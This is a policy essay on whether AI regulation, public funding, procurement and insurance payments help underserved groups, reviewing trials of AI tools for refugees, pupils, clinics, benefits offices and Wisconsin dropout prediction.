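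Despite these worries, the share of EU companies using AI rose from 8.1% in 2023 to 20% in 2025, according to Eurostat's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026). It might have risen faster without the AI Act, which people often blame for Europe's lag behind the United States. But Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, attribute an important share of the gap to differences in the kinds of workers and companies, and find that adoption is closely linked to how companies manage their staff. The Next Web's *Why EU business AI adoption is rising and still not catching up* mostly attributes the lag to scarce capital and skills. Light regulation doesn't guarantee demand. In a recent US government survey, nearly 82% of firms with fewer than five employees said AI was not applicable to their business, according to JBizNews' *U.S. Census Bureau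 Finds Only 18% of American Businesses Are Using AI* (2026).

So legal worries probably discourage some companies from using AI. But these studies count a shop that gives up a marketing tool the same as a clinic that gives up a translation tool, and only the clinic's decision matters for equity.

### Who would pay for the missing tools?

A simpler explanation for why companies don't build tools for underserved groups is that these groups have little money. Pierson and colleagues expect markets to reward such tools too little, regardless of audit laws.

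Suppose a chatbot in a language with few speakers costs $500,000 to build, and the hospitals that need it can pay a total of $100,000. A developer would lose $400,000 even without regulation, so nobody would build it. Requiring a $50,000 impact assessment would increase the loss but would not change the outcome. The requirement would stop only products that would otherwise make a profit of less than $50,000, such as one that costs $500,000 and earns $530,000.

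Medicine offers a precedent. In 2002, Patrice Trouiller and colleagues found that only 16 of the 1,393 new drugs brought to market between 1975 and 1999 were for tropical diseases or tuberculosis, which mainly affect poor people. Drug regulation is expensive, but companies developed plenty of heart drugs, which were regulated too, so the cost of regulation alone doesn't explain the gap.

Regulation is also a poor explanation for the missing chatbot in particular. Neither of Colorado's acts would normally have covered a chatbot that only answers questions. Older laws on malpractice and medical devices may deter some developers, but abandoning bias audits wouldn't remove those laws.

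Still, Pierson and colleagues assert the market explanation without testing it, and it fits some products badly. Investment banks can afford a hiring tool that finds them more diverse candidates, so lack of money wouldn't explain why they gave one up. Lack of demand could still play a part, since a bank may buy hiring software to save time and care little about whom it finds. But fear of an audit is a more plausible reason for dropping a tool that already works than for never building one.

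The effect of regulation could also change as AI gets cheaper to build. If the chatbot cost $60,000 to build and hospitals paid $100,000 for it, the developer would make a $40,000 profit. The $50,000 assessment would turn that into a $10,000 loss. A rule that makes no difference while development is expensive can therefore become the main obstacle once development gets cheaper, unless the cost of complying also falls.

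### Could safeguards increase use?

Rules might instead encourage people to use AI by making it more trustworthy. A patient may be more willing to ask a chatbot about her medicine if she knows that the hospital has tested it in her language. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation* (2025) argues more broadly that the EU's rules give companies the structure and accountability they need for lasting progress. It acknowledges opposing views, such as the warning in the Draghi report on European competitiveness that excessive regulation could hold the EU back.

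This is compatible with the experiment on managers, because managers decide whether to buy a tool and patients decide whether to use it. Suppose ten hospitals of equal size each buy a chatbot, and 20% of their patients use it. If a testing rule leads two of the hospitals to drop the chatbot but raises use at the other eight to 30%, the total number of users rises by a fifth. The patients at the two hospitals that drop it are worse off, though, and they may be the poorest.

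There is little good evidence that regulating for harm holds back helpful uses. ARI, an advocacy group, found that people search for ChatGPT more in US states with more AI laws, and suggests in *State level AI laws may drive adoption of AI tools* that the laws may be part of the reason. But a state with many technology workers would probably have both more searches and more laws, and searching for a chatbot doesn't show that someone would trust it with a medical question.

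Rules could also help by changing what developers work on. According to the Brookings summary, regulation may slow the companies that use AI while pushing the companies that make it to invest in neglected areas. An audit law could have this effect on hiring software by creating demand for tools with smaller gaps between groups. It wouldn't do much for a group that no product serves, because there would be nothing to audit.

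### What would settle it?

Researchers could count how many tools for underserved groups are launched before and after a rule takes effect, both in places that adopt it and in similar places that don't. They would also need to count tools for everyone else, in case the whole industry was growing or shrinking. Suppose launches of chatbots in small languages fell from 20 a year to 12 in states with a new rule and stayed at 20 elsewhere, while launches of English chatbots didn't change anywhere. That would be strong evidence that the rule was holding back useful tools. If hardly anyone launched a small-language chatbot in any state, weak demand would be the better explanation for the shortage.

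A subsidy would be a less informative test, because enough money can offset either a compliance cost or a lack of customers. Researchers would have to count users as well as products to find out whether safeguards build trust.

For hiring, researchers would have to compare whom employers hired with an AI tool and without it. Counting the tools in use isn't enough, because an employer that gives one up may have made its hiring fairer or less fair. The EU's duties for hiring systems are due to start eight months before those for AI in medical devices, which would let researchers compare the two industries. But companies may change their plans before a deadline, so the counting would have to start well in advance. In Colorado, where the new act applies from January 2027, it would have to start almost immediately.

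## What does promoting equity require of governments?

In the last section's example, a chatbot in a language with few speakers cost $500,000 to build, and the hospitals that needed it could pay only $100,000. A health ministry can cover the other $400,000, but the money alone may not make patients better off. The ministry also has to find out what they need, buy something that works and keep paying for it.

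### One chatbot from start to finish

The ministry should begin by asking the patients, since officials may imagine a typed chatbot that many patients can't use. India's Press Information Bureau, the government's news office, lists dependence on reading and typing as a barrier, alongside complicated screens and software that doesn't understand local languages or accents. If many older speakers of the language can't read it, a typed chatbot will mostly help younger ones. The ministry would learn this from a few afternoons with patients and interpreters, before spending much.

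Co-design goes further than asking, because the people who will use a tool help decide what it does. For tools that track violence against women, Pierson and colleagues recommend that developers co-design with activists from many countries who already do that work. The ministry should hear from more than one kind of person, since a council of elders may not know what a pregnant teenager would ask.

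The patients may not want the chatbot at all, because they fear that officials will read their questions or would rather have two more interpreters. Consulting them achieves little unless the ministry is free to spend the money on interpreters instead. According to *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026), New Zealand's guidance on generative AI requires public agencies to assess the effects on Māori, consult iwi (tribes) and respect Māori control over data about them.

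If the patients do want it, the ministry has to choose in advance which measure should improve, or it will be tempted to report whichever figure went up. The number of conversations is easy to count, but a vendor can raise it by giving vague answers that make people ask again. The share of patients who know their correct dose a week after leaving hospital is a better measure, although someone has to phone them to find out.

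The developer then needs recordings and medical vocabulary in the language, and the ministry needs a test. Pierson and colleagues want research funders to pay for tests that use real questions from underserved patients and check for stereotyping, and for basic research on false answers. Testing in English isn't enough, because a chatbot might refuse to recommend a dangerous dose in English but recommend it in the patients' own language. According to Adams and colleagues, participants in a 2025 exercise in Singapore who tried to make AI systems misbehave succeeded more often in 10 Asia-Pacific languages than in English.

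If the ministry's contract requires only "support for 40 languages", a vendor can add automatic translation to an English chatbot and still get paid. The ministry could instead require that bilingual nurses judge the answers to 100 real questions and find at least 85 correct and none dangerous. It should also keep the recordings so that it can change vendors later.

After a medical AI tool launches, someone has to pay for computing, updates when medical advice changes, and a nurse to check its answers. A pilot that works can still close for lack of this money. *Implementation Mapping of the Collaborative University of California Teleophthalmology Initiative (CUTI)* describes four campuses that photographed patients' eyes in ordinary clinics. They examined 7,450 patients in 2022, and insurers rejected fewer than a fifth of their claims, but all four were unsure whether they could afford to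 continue.

The chatbot also has to lead to care. If it tells a woman with chest pain to ring the hospital, somebody who speaks her language must answer. Researchers report in Managed Healthcare Executive's *Coverage for remote screening for diabetic retinopathy is declining and creating disparities* that fewer than half of patients saw an eye specialist after a remote screening, though some of those who didn't may have had healthy eyes. Adams and colleagues say that SARA, the Dominican Republic's government chatbot for women facing violence, connects them to shelters, legal support and an emergency line. Pierson and colleagues want such tools to supplement existing care. If a ministry dismissed interpreters to pay for the chatbot, it would remove people the chatbot depends on.

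Finally, the ministry has to measure who benefits. Suppose 10,000 people use the chatbot in its first year, but 8,000 of them speak good English and could have used the old one. The ministry could report 10,000 users even though it meant to help only 2,000 of them. To find out whether those 2,000 are better off, it could launch the chatbot in half of its hospitals, chosen at random, and compare them with the rest. Where mistakes could hurt people, Cuéllar and colleagues recommend randomised trials like this, followed by monitoring after launch.

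### Research grants

Grants suit the early stages of a project, when nobody knows whether the product will work. Singapore is spending 70 million Singapore dollars (a little over US$50 million) on language models for Southeast Asia. The programme builds on SEA-LION, which supports 13 regional languages. Adams and colleagues name three of these, Thai, Vietnamese and Indonesian, which each have tens of millions of speakers. A grant programme for neglected languages can therefore still leave out those with the fewest speakers.

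This is one form of the general objection that officials may choose badly. They may favour a language that many voters speak or a university they already know. Expert reviewers can judge whether a proposal is technically sound, but they have no special authority on whose needs should come first.

One response is to fund a language's speakers directly. In 2019 New Zealand's government granted Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, NZ$13 million over seven years for language technology. The station had already built speech recognition using more than 300 hours of recorded Māori speech, which it collected in ten days by asking community groups to compete. In Africa, a volunteer research network called Masakhane published translation datasets and tests for more than 30 languages in 2020, with help from many speakers who had no formal training in the field.

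Officials can also limit the cost of a mistake by paying in stages. The ministry could give five teams $20,000 each to show patients a rough version, then fund only the team whose version patients found useful. This takes longer than choosing one team at the start, and a team that loses may have taken up months of the community's time.

### Procurement

Governments can also create demand by promising to buy. Cuéllar and colleagues note that two US government programmes, the Apollo moon landings and the Minuteman missile, used over 95% of the computer chips made in 1965. This gave manufacturers enough practice to enter the much larger commercial market by the end of the decade. A chatbot in a language with few speakers has no such market, so the ministry may have to remain its main customer indefinitely.

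Few governments have rules on buying AI. Adams and colleagues looked for policies on fair and accountable AI procurement in 135 countries and found them in 26%. Only 15 countries had both a policy and some activity to carry it out. Chile's directive guides agencies from defining the problem to managing the contract, and covers bias and auditing. Australia's framework calls for proof of performance testing, and for suppliers to share enough knowledge that the agency doesn't become dependent on them.

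These rules mostly make a purchase safer once an agency has decided to buy. To promote equity, the ministry would also have to ask for the service patients lack and pay for results among the people who need it.

Vaccines offer a precedent for paying by results. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to subsidise vaccines for poor countries against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of pneumonia. Companies received the subsidy only for vaccines that met a set standard, and had to keep selling them afterwards at a capped price. The economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder reported in 2020 that the programme had helped immunise more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives.

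It also shows how the benefits can go to vendors. Médecins Sans Frontières complained that most of the subsidy went to Pfizer and GSK, which were already earning large profits from these vaccines in rich countries. Both companies' vaccines were close to completion before the programme began, so the programme probably did more to get them delivered than invented. A ministry could reduce this problem by checking what vendors would supply anyway and by capping the price of its chatbot.

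Payment by results can also exclude the best suppliers. A local company run by speakers of the language may not be able to wait a year for its money, while a multinational can. Paying part of the price in advance would help, though the ministry would lose that money if the company failed.

### Insurance payments

If an insurer pays a clinic each time it uses a tool, the clinic has a reason to keep using the tool after the grant ends. The United States has tried this with AI screening for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. In 2018 the Food and Drug Administration approved a system that photographs the eye and gives a result without a doctor. According to KFF Health News, someone with a high-school education can operate it after a few hours of training, so it should suit clinics that have no eye specialist.

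A billing code for AI eye screening took effect in January 2021, and that year Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, set a national rate of $45.36. In *Characterizing the clinical adoption of medical AI through U.S. insurance claims*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2023) searched 16 billion claims up to June 2023 and found 15,097 for this screening. They also checked where clinics had billed for any of 16 AI procedures.

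| | Zip codes with AI claims | Zip codes in a sample of all claims | All US zip codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median household income above $100,000 | 32% | 17% | 10% |
| Metropolitan | 89% | 87% | 41% |

AI billing was concentrated in rich areas. It was also concentrated in cities, but hardly more than medical billing in general. The billing data cover expensive heart and liver tests as well as eye screening. They come mostly from commercial insurers, so they omit many older and poorer patients.

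A later study of eye screening alone, reported by Hutton (2024) in *Study examines the use of AI–based detection of diabetic retinopathy*, found a different pattern in records from 62 US health care organisations. More than 80% of the patients who had AI screening were in the South and almost half were Black, compared with 40% and about a quarter of those who had other eye imaging. So this tool may have reached a disadvantaged group even though medical AI as a whole favoured rich areas. But only 3,440 patients had the screening, and a few large Southern hospitals could account for most of them.

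Those patients were fewer than one in 1,000 of the people with diabetes in the records. The rate barely changed, from 58 per 100,000 patients in 2021 to 58.6 in 2023, while use of older kinds of remote imaging nearly tripled. Wu and colleagues found rapid growth in their own data, but it started from almost nothing. A billing code evidently doesn't guarantee that clinics will use a tool.

Cost may be one reason. Wu and colleagues cite research suggesting that a clinic could lose money on every patient it screens. Even if the fee covers the cost of each screening, it may not cover the equipment. If a camera and software cost $15,000 a year and a clinic earns $45 per screening, it needs to screen 334 patients a year to break even. A large suburban practice can manage that, but a rural clinic with 150 diabetic patients would lose $8,250 a year.

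If a government raised the fee that every practice receives for AI eye screening, much of the extra money would go to practices that already had enough patients. It could instead give small clinics a fixed sum for the equipment, or pay more where specialists are scarce. It would also have to check whose insurance covers the screening. Managed Healthcare Executive reports that coverage for remote eye screening in general was lower for patients who were Black, female, older or poorer. In Canada, AI eye screening has no billing rate, according to AJMC (2026).

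A fee per screening also pays for the photograph but not for follow-up care. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Assisted Diagnostic Tool Shown to Reduce Eye Care Disparities* (2026) quotes a researcher's warning that a referral doesn't guarantee people will attend an eye exam. An insurer could hold back part of the fee until the patient has seen a specialist, but clinics might then avoid patients who find it hard to travel. Paying for transport and a bilingual receptionist would carry less risk of excluding those patients.

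Britain's public health service pays for diabetic retinopathy screening as a national programme. According to Retinal Physician's *Updates in the Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Landscape*, the programme's centres screen 80% of newly registered patients within a year, and trained staff do some of the work that doctors would otherwise do. This would be harder to copy in the United States because it has so many separate insurers. The comparison suggests that who organises and pays for screening may matter more than whether a computer reads the retinal photographs.

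### Public language data and computing

A government can also build the parts that many tools need. Suppose $350,000 of the chatbot's $500,000 cost is for speech recognition and translation. If the government provides these for free, the developer needs only $150,000. The hospitals can pay $100,000 of that, so the subsidy falls from $400,000 to $50,000. The next developer to work in the language saves money too.

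India's Bhashini platform does this on a large scale. According to the Ministry of Education's *AI Language Assamese and Other Languages* (2026), a written answer to parliament, the platform offers more than 350 language models and 246 million pairs of matching sentences that anyone can use. More than 70 research institutes helped build the models. Construction World's *Bhashini Samudaye Onboards Over 10,000 Contributors* describes a scheme through which individuals and organisations create and label data for the platform.

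Unlike most pilots, Bhashini has reached wide use. News On AIR (2026) reported that by March 2026 it supported over 500 government websites and ran its models more than 15 million times a day. But these figures don't show who benefited, because translating a tax page for someone who also reads English counts the same as answering a farmer who has no other way to ask. The ministry's answer to parliament gives neither the platform's cost nor any measure of whether people received better services, so parliament could not use it to judge the platform's value for money.

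The answer also shows that speakers of some languages can still miss out. The member of parliament had asked about languages spoken in Assam, including Assamese, Bengali and Bishnupriya Manipuri. The minister described work on Assamese and Bengali but didn't mention Bishnupriya Manipuri, which is not one of the 22 languages that India's constitution lists for official support.

Computing is a separate, larger expense. In March 2024, India approved the IndiaAI Mission, a national programme with a five-year budget of 103.7 billion rupees (a little over $1 billion), according to the Press Information Bureau. The Central Bureau of Communication's *Mann ki Baat* (2026) reports that by early 2026 the programme had supplied over 38,000 GPUs, the chips that run most AI, at subsidised rates. The programme also supports a public store of 7,541 datasets and 273 models.

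Spending has lagged behind the announcements. *IT committee flags funding cuts and delays* reports that by December 2025 the ministry in charge had spent 2.56 billion rupees that financial year, or 32% of an allocation the government had already cut. For 2026–27 the ministry asked for 20 billion and got 10 billion. It told parliament's Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology that the early work had gone into setting up institutions, consulting and writing guidelines. That is a reasonable explanation for a new programme, but a developer who had relied on the five-year figure might already have run out of money.

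An international AI summit in India in February 2026 drew commitments of around $250 billion for AI infrastructure, according to FinTech BizNews' *AI Capabilities Fit To Local Languages, Use-Cases*. That is roughly 200 times the budget of the IndiaAI Mission. Data centres can make AI cheaper for everyone, but they don't supply recordings of small languages such as Bishnupriya Manipuri. For such a language, a few hundred thousand dollars for recordings may achieve more than a share of a data centre. Public datasets are among the aims of Current AI, a partnership that began in 2025 with $400 million in pledges from governments, foundations and companies.

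A recording project must decide who may use its recordings. Bhashini's are open, so any developer can build on them, including a foreign company that charges the speakers for the result. Te Hiku Media licenses its recordings only for uses that benefit Māori. This protects the people recorded, but fewer developers will work in the language. A community may prefer open access if it fears neglect, or restricted access if it fears exploitation, which is another reason to ask before recording.

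### From naming groups to paying for them

Many governments mention disadvantaged groups in their AI policies without doing much for them. Adams and colleagues found that 55 of the 135 countries they studied had a law, strategy or guideline that addressed gender and AI, but only 24 of those showed any evidence of implementing it. For children's rights, the figures were 55 and 27. Across all topics, they found evidence of implementation in 55% of cases (66% in developed countries and 45% in developing ones).

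Even 55% may be too high, because a single activity counts as action. Seventy countries had run training courses and workshops, which were among the most common activities, while no more than 25 had a system for monitoring and evaluation. A ministry could count as having acted if it named the patients' language in its AI strategy and held one workshop about it. But the researchers relied on public evidence, so they may have missed work that governments did not publicise.

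Most of the policies are also unenforceable, particularly in developing countries, where 78% are non-binding. Adams and colleagues want governments to move from naming groups to setting obligations and providing funding, oversight and ways to get redress. In language technology, more countries run initiatives than have policies, and few require anything of developers. Adams and colleagues treat this as a weakness.

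Promoting equity requires governments to provide funding as well as pass laws. If a law required every medical chatbot to support a language with 20,000 speakers, some companies would add poor automatic translation and others would leave the market. Funding is more likely to produce a good tool, but it is easier to withdraw than a legal requirement. The IndiaAI Mission's allocation, for example, was halved, and patients can't demand that a ministry renew a grant. A statutory duty to provide the service would give patients something to enforce, provided that it came with a budget.

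Governments also promise participation without always giving groups the power to influence policy. Of the 73 countries with a national AI policy, 37 consulted civil society organisations while drafting it, and only 25 of the policies gave them a continuing role. Groups that a government consults only once can't object later if a system, such as a chatbot, proves useless.

### Accountability for spending

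A bias audit of a chatbot can't show whether a ministry should have bought it, or whether the money for it reached a developer. A spending programme therefore needs its own kind of accountability, in addition to safety tests of what it buys.

Much of this means making commitments before spending the money. Suppose 20,000 speakers of the language leave hospital each year, and 55% of them know their correct dose a week later. The ministry could publish that figure, set a target of 70% within two years, and promise to move the money to interpreters if the figure is still below 60% after one year. Without a published minimum, officials who have announced a chatbot will find it hard to admit that it failed.

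During the programme, the ministry should publish what it has paid and to whom, and report results separately for the people the programme was meant to reach, including those who tried the chatbot and gave up. Someone outside the ministry and the vendor should check the results. India's parliamentary committee shows that outsiders can expose slow spending if they can demand figures, but its figures covered only spending and included nothing about patients. Patients' representatives should also see the results and be able to have the chatbot changed or withdrawn.

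The ministry also has to compare the chatbot with other ways of spending the money. If it spends $600,000 on the chatbot and 3,000 more patients know their correct dose than at similar hospitals without one, it has spent $200 per additional patient. If interpreters could have achieved the same result for $150 per patient, they would have been the better purchase, even though the chatbot worked.

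## Have AI tools meant to help underserved groups worked?

Some have. In recent randomised trials, AI tools raised employment among refugees in Switzerland and test scores among pupils in Nigeria and Sierra Leone, though the tutoring programmes did more for pupils who were already ahead. In Kenya, clinic staff with an AI adviser wrote better notes, but their patients did not clearly recover better. Wisconsin spent about a decade predicting which pupils would leave school early, and researchers still can't tell whether the predictions led more of them to graduate.

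### Three meanings of success

An AI tool can raise the average, help the people who are worst off, or narrow the gap between groups, but it may do one without doing the others. Suppose half the pupils in a school score 60 on a reading test and the other half score 40. The school can choose between three tutoring programmes.

| | Strong readers | Weak readers | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
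| No programme | 60 | 40 | 50 | 20 |
| Programme A | 72 | 42 | 57 | 30 |
| Programme B | 61 | 47 | 54 | 14 |
| Programme C | 50 | 40 | 45 | 10 |

Programme A produces the highest average, and B helps weak readers most. C leaves the smallest gap, but only because strong readers do worse under it. An official who has promised to help weak readers should choose B.

The gap also depends on which groups are compared. If a poor district adopted A, it might catch up with richer districts while the gap between its own strong and weak readers widened.

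### Refugees in Switzerland

Switzerland distributes refugees among its 26 cantons by quota, mostly without asking where they want to live. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of GeoMatch, software that predicts where each refugee is most likely to find work. Between January 2020 and June 2023, the migration office randomly gave 2,000 cases (single refugees or families) either GeoMatch's recommendation or a canton drawn at random from those with room. Placement officers could overrule either recommendation, but didn't know whether it came from GeoMatch or the random draw.

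Adults in the comparison group worked in 22.3% of the months in their first three years. GeoMatch raised that by 2.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from just above zero to 4.3. The effect grew with time. After 36 months, at least one person had a job in 47.7% of the comparison cases, and GeoMatch raised that by 5.2 points. Both groups had the same number of places in each canton, so the gain had to come from better choices about who went where, rather than from sending everyone to the cantons with the most jobs.

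GeoMatch did almost nothing for people placed in 2020 and 2021, but the gain for people placed in 2022 and 2023 was 3.9 points. The researchers did not plan this comparison in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. Their explanation is plausible, though. The model's first predictions came from data collected before the pandemic, when the labour market was different. They retrained the model roughly every three months, but this probably helped only slowly because it takes three years to see how a placement turns out.

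The gains were spread widely. For almost every level of employment, a larger share of GeoMatch cases reached at least that level. But this compares whole groups, so gains for some families can hide losses for others in their new cantons. The evidence is also thin for the worst-off cases, in which no adult found any work in three years. The share of cases in which someone worked at some point was 2.3 percentage points higher with GeoMatch, but the confidence interval ran from a fall of 1.6 to a rise of 6.1. The effect on steady work was clearer, as the share of cases in which someone kept a job for at least six months was 5.6 percentage points higher.

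The trial also cannot show whether the gap between refugees and other residents narrowed, because the researchers did not check whether refugees took jobs that would have gone to other people.

Bansak and colleagues assume that GeoMatch costs 50 Swiss francs per adult to run, and they estimate that the government gains about 1,300 francs per adult after paying that cost, mostly because refugees with jobs need less support and pay taxes. The 50 francs exclude the cost of developing the software. Several of the researchers had invented the method they were testing, but they used official employment records and registered their analysis plan before receiving those records.

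### Tutoring in Nigeria and Sierra Leone

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) tested an after-school English programme at nine public schools in Benin City, Nigeria. About half of the eligible pupils, who were typically 15, wanted to join, and the researchers chose participants from this group by lottery. For six weeks in 2024, those chosen could attend two 90-minute sessions a week, where they shared a computer in pairs and practised with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. A teacher gave them the opening prompt and kept them on task.

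Winning a place raised English scores by 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to roughly the 60th percentile. The winners also scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on the school's ordinary exam, which covered the whole year's work. Both effects are large compared with the median of 0.10 that *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) cites from 747 randomised trials of education programmes.

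But the winners also got up to 18 hours of extra supervised study. A teacher with a textbook might have produced some of the same gain in that time, and the trial had no comparison group taught that way.

A later trial in Sierra Leone mostly avoids this problem because the AI lessons replaced ordinary ones. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports that 24 of 48 mathematics classes spent half their lessons using Guided Learning, a feature of Google's Gemini chatbot that mostly asks pupils questions and seldom gives them solutions. The 1,763 pupils were in the first years of secondary school, and teachers in both groups had the same training. After eight weeks of lessons, the Gemini classes were ahead by 0.26 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.03 to 0.49). The Gemini classes also used tablets or computers, so some of the gain may have come from the novelty of the equipment.

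Pupils with higher starting scores gained more, and the benefit rose by about 0.2 for each standard deviation of starting score. If that relationship is linear, a pupil one standard deviation above the average gained about 0.45, and a pupil one standard deviation below gained about 0.06. The programme therefore resembled A in the table.

In Nigeria, pupils at every level gained, but again stronger pupils and those from better-off homes gained more. Girls had started behind boys and gained more than boys did. The programme therefore narrowed the gap between girls and boys but widened the gap between strong and weak pupils.

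Google and Fab AI admit that new educational technology often widens gaps, and suspect that weaker pupils lack motivation, computer skills or fluent reading. Reading seems a likely obstacle, since a pupil who struggles to read a maths problem will also struggle to read a tutor's written explanation. A tutor that speaks, or an easier version, might help pupils who are behind more, but a school would have to test that.

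An earlier experiment in Kenya shows that an average can also hide harm. Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave some of 640 small-business owners access to a GPT-4 adviser through WhatsApp. On average, the adviser made no difference. But owners whose businesses had been doing well improved their results by about 15%, while those who had been struggling did about 8% worse. The researchers attributed the difference to struggling owners asking for help with harder problems.

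Teachers may have protected weaker pupils from something similar. De Simone and colleagues wrote prompts that told Copilot to act as a tutor and not simply give answers. They cite a Turkish study in which pupils who relied too heavily on a chatbot learned less in the long term. In *Effective and Scalable Math Support*, Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues studied an AI tutor that pupils in Ghana used more independently. They gave some of about 500 pupils a phone for one hour a week to practise maths with the tutor over WhatsApp. Those pupils' scores rose by 0.36 standard deviations, so a teacher may not always be essential.

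Nobody knows how long the gains in Sierra Leone will last. The lessons ended on 5 December 2025, and the AEA RCT Registry, where economists register trials, records that data collection finished five days later. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* reports an experiment on university students in which roughly half the benefit of a single AI-assisted session remained after a week, although that estimate is imprecise.

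De Simone and colleagues predict that a full year of their programme would raise scores by 1.2 to 2.2 standard deviations. They assume that pupils would learn as much in the last session as in the first, which is unlikely, so the six-week result is a much better guide to what a school could expect.

### Clinics in Kenya and Baltimore

In Kenya, clinical officers with a three-year diploma do much of the work that doctors do in richer countries. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. In the trial, 52 of 103 officers, chosen at random, got an AI tool that read their notes during a visit and warned of possible mistakes. The officers saw 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

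Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the adviser and 2.0% of the others. However, the two groups of officers worked at different mixes of clinics. After adjustment for this difference, the adviser appeared to prevent about 5 failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures to 1 more. The trial therefore makes a large benefit unlikely, but it can't distinguish a small benefit from none.

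Officers with the adviser did write better notes, and experts more often approved of their diagnoses and treatment plans. The officers might have done even better if they had followed its advice more often. Experts reviewed 1,000 of its most serious warnings and judged 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers fully followed only 20% of the warnings and ignored 23%. The experts considered 72% of the officers' responses unjustified.

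A study of 40,000 visits in the same clinics had already found that an almost identical tool reduced errors in diagnosis and treatment. Both results can be true because most patients with a cough or a fever get better even if the officer makes a mistake, so a tool can prevent many mistakes without preventing many treatment failures. Agweyu and colleagues report that researchers might need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on rare events such as deaths.

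A health ministry might sensibly use the adviser without waiting for that proof. The AI cost about 4 cents per patient, so if it does prevent 5 failures per 1,000 patients, preventing each one costs $8, plus the cost of installing and maintaining the software. The ministry could not claim that the adviser narrows health gaps, because the trial included no better-served patients for comparison.

AI has had a much clearer effect where it saves people a trip. In 2024, Risa Wolf and colleagues reported a trial of 164 diabetes patients aged 8 to 21 at clinics in Baltimore. Everyone offered an AI eye exam during a diabetes appointment completed it, while 22% of those referred to an eye doctor in the usual way had an exam within six months. Of the 25 patients whose AI exam found a problem, 16 then saw an eye doctor.

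Much of that benefit probably came from having the camera at the clinic. A clinic could instead send the photograph to a doctor elsewhere, though the patient would have to wait for the result. Few American clinics have adopted AI eye exams since the trial, as the billing records in the last section showed.

Some promising medical models have never been tested on patients in a trial. In 2021, Pierson and colleagues trained a model on knee X-rays to find causes of pain that the usual grading system misses. Differences in the model's X-ray readings accounted for 43% of the gap in pain between Black and white patients, compared with 9% for the usual grades. Surgeons using the model might offer operations to more Black patients whose pain they now attribute to causes outside the knee. The study analysed existing records, so it can't show whether surgeons would do this or whether the operations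 would reduce patients' pain.

### Benefits offices and courts

Many American families don't get benefits they are entitled to because the rules are hard to understand. Nava Labs built a chatbot that explains the rules in plain language to the caseworkers who help these families. According to Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, the chatbot improved caseworkers' accuracy by 40% on average in a randomised trial, and most of all on the hardest cases. The trial included 125 caseworkers, according to the trade publication ExecutiveBiz.

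A 14-week pilot in Los Angeles was less encouraging, because caseworkers used the chatbot less as time passed. They may have learned the rules from it and needed it less, or found it not useful enough to justify the effort. More accurate caseworkers ought to help more families, but accuracy is an intermediate result, like the notes in Kenya. A better test would be whether families who qualify for food assistance receive it.

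AI can also help the officials who decide claims. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial and found that generative AI may reduce variation between officials. That would be fairer to claimants, whose payments would depend less on which official handled their case, unless the officials all started making the same mistake.

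There is less evidence on legal aid. Stanford University (2026) reported in August that its researchers were running a randomised trial and had a grant to test more ways of helping people who go to court without a lawyer. *Reducing Barriers to Participation in Eviction Court* (Bernal and Caspi, 2026) is a registered trial with tenants facing eviction in Los Angeles and is due to end in December 2027.

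An older kind of online help gives reason for caution. Researchers in Arizona sent tenants a link to a website where they could look up their case, find possible defences and fill in court forms. The link did not improve court attendance or case results overall. Hispanic tenants who received it became more likely to face a writ of restitution, the order that lets a landlord take back a home, according to the National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *Study finds self-help assistance caused harm for AZ tenants*. The coalition campaigns for tenants to have lawyers, so the finding supports its position. The website was not an AI tool. A good chatbot could answer questions that a form can't, but it could also give a tenant the confidence to make a bad argument in court.

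### Dropout predictions in Wisconsin

Around 94% of white pupils in Wisconsin finish high school on time, compared with 75% of Black pupils. In 2012 the state began giving schools a risk score for every pupil in the middle grades, so that counsellors could help those most likely to drop out. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) studied nearly ten years of these scores.

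The predictions were good. About 97% of pupils rated low-risk graduated on time, compared with 70% of those rated high-risk. To find out whether the ratings helped, the researchers compared pupils just above the cut-off for a high-risk rating with pupils just below it, who were otherwise very similar. A high-risk rating seemed to raise the chance of graduating by 5%, but the confidence interval ran from a fall of 2% to a rise of 12%, so the ratings may have helped or made no difference.

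One possible reason is that schools can't tell from a score what to do. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the state gave schools no firm instructions for acting on the scores and kept no systematic record of the help pupils received. Even a perfect prediction would not have helped a high-risk boy if his counsellor had no tutor to offer him.

Wisconsin may not have needed individual scores. Five schools accounted for 10% of its dropouts, and Perdomo and colleagues calculated that the state could have chosen pupils just as effectively by using facts about their schools and districts, such as size, budget and poverty. That would have been cheaper and easier to explain. The individual scores could also be unfair, putting a white pupil ahead of a non-white pupil whose true risk was the same.

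After journalists at The Markup (2023) investigated the system, officials scrutinized it, and its use ended that year. Perdomo told the journalists that predictions for whole schools or districts would have been just as reliable and much easier to act on.

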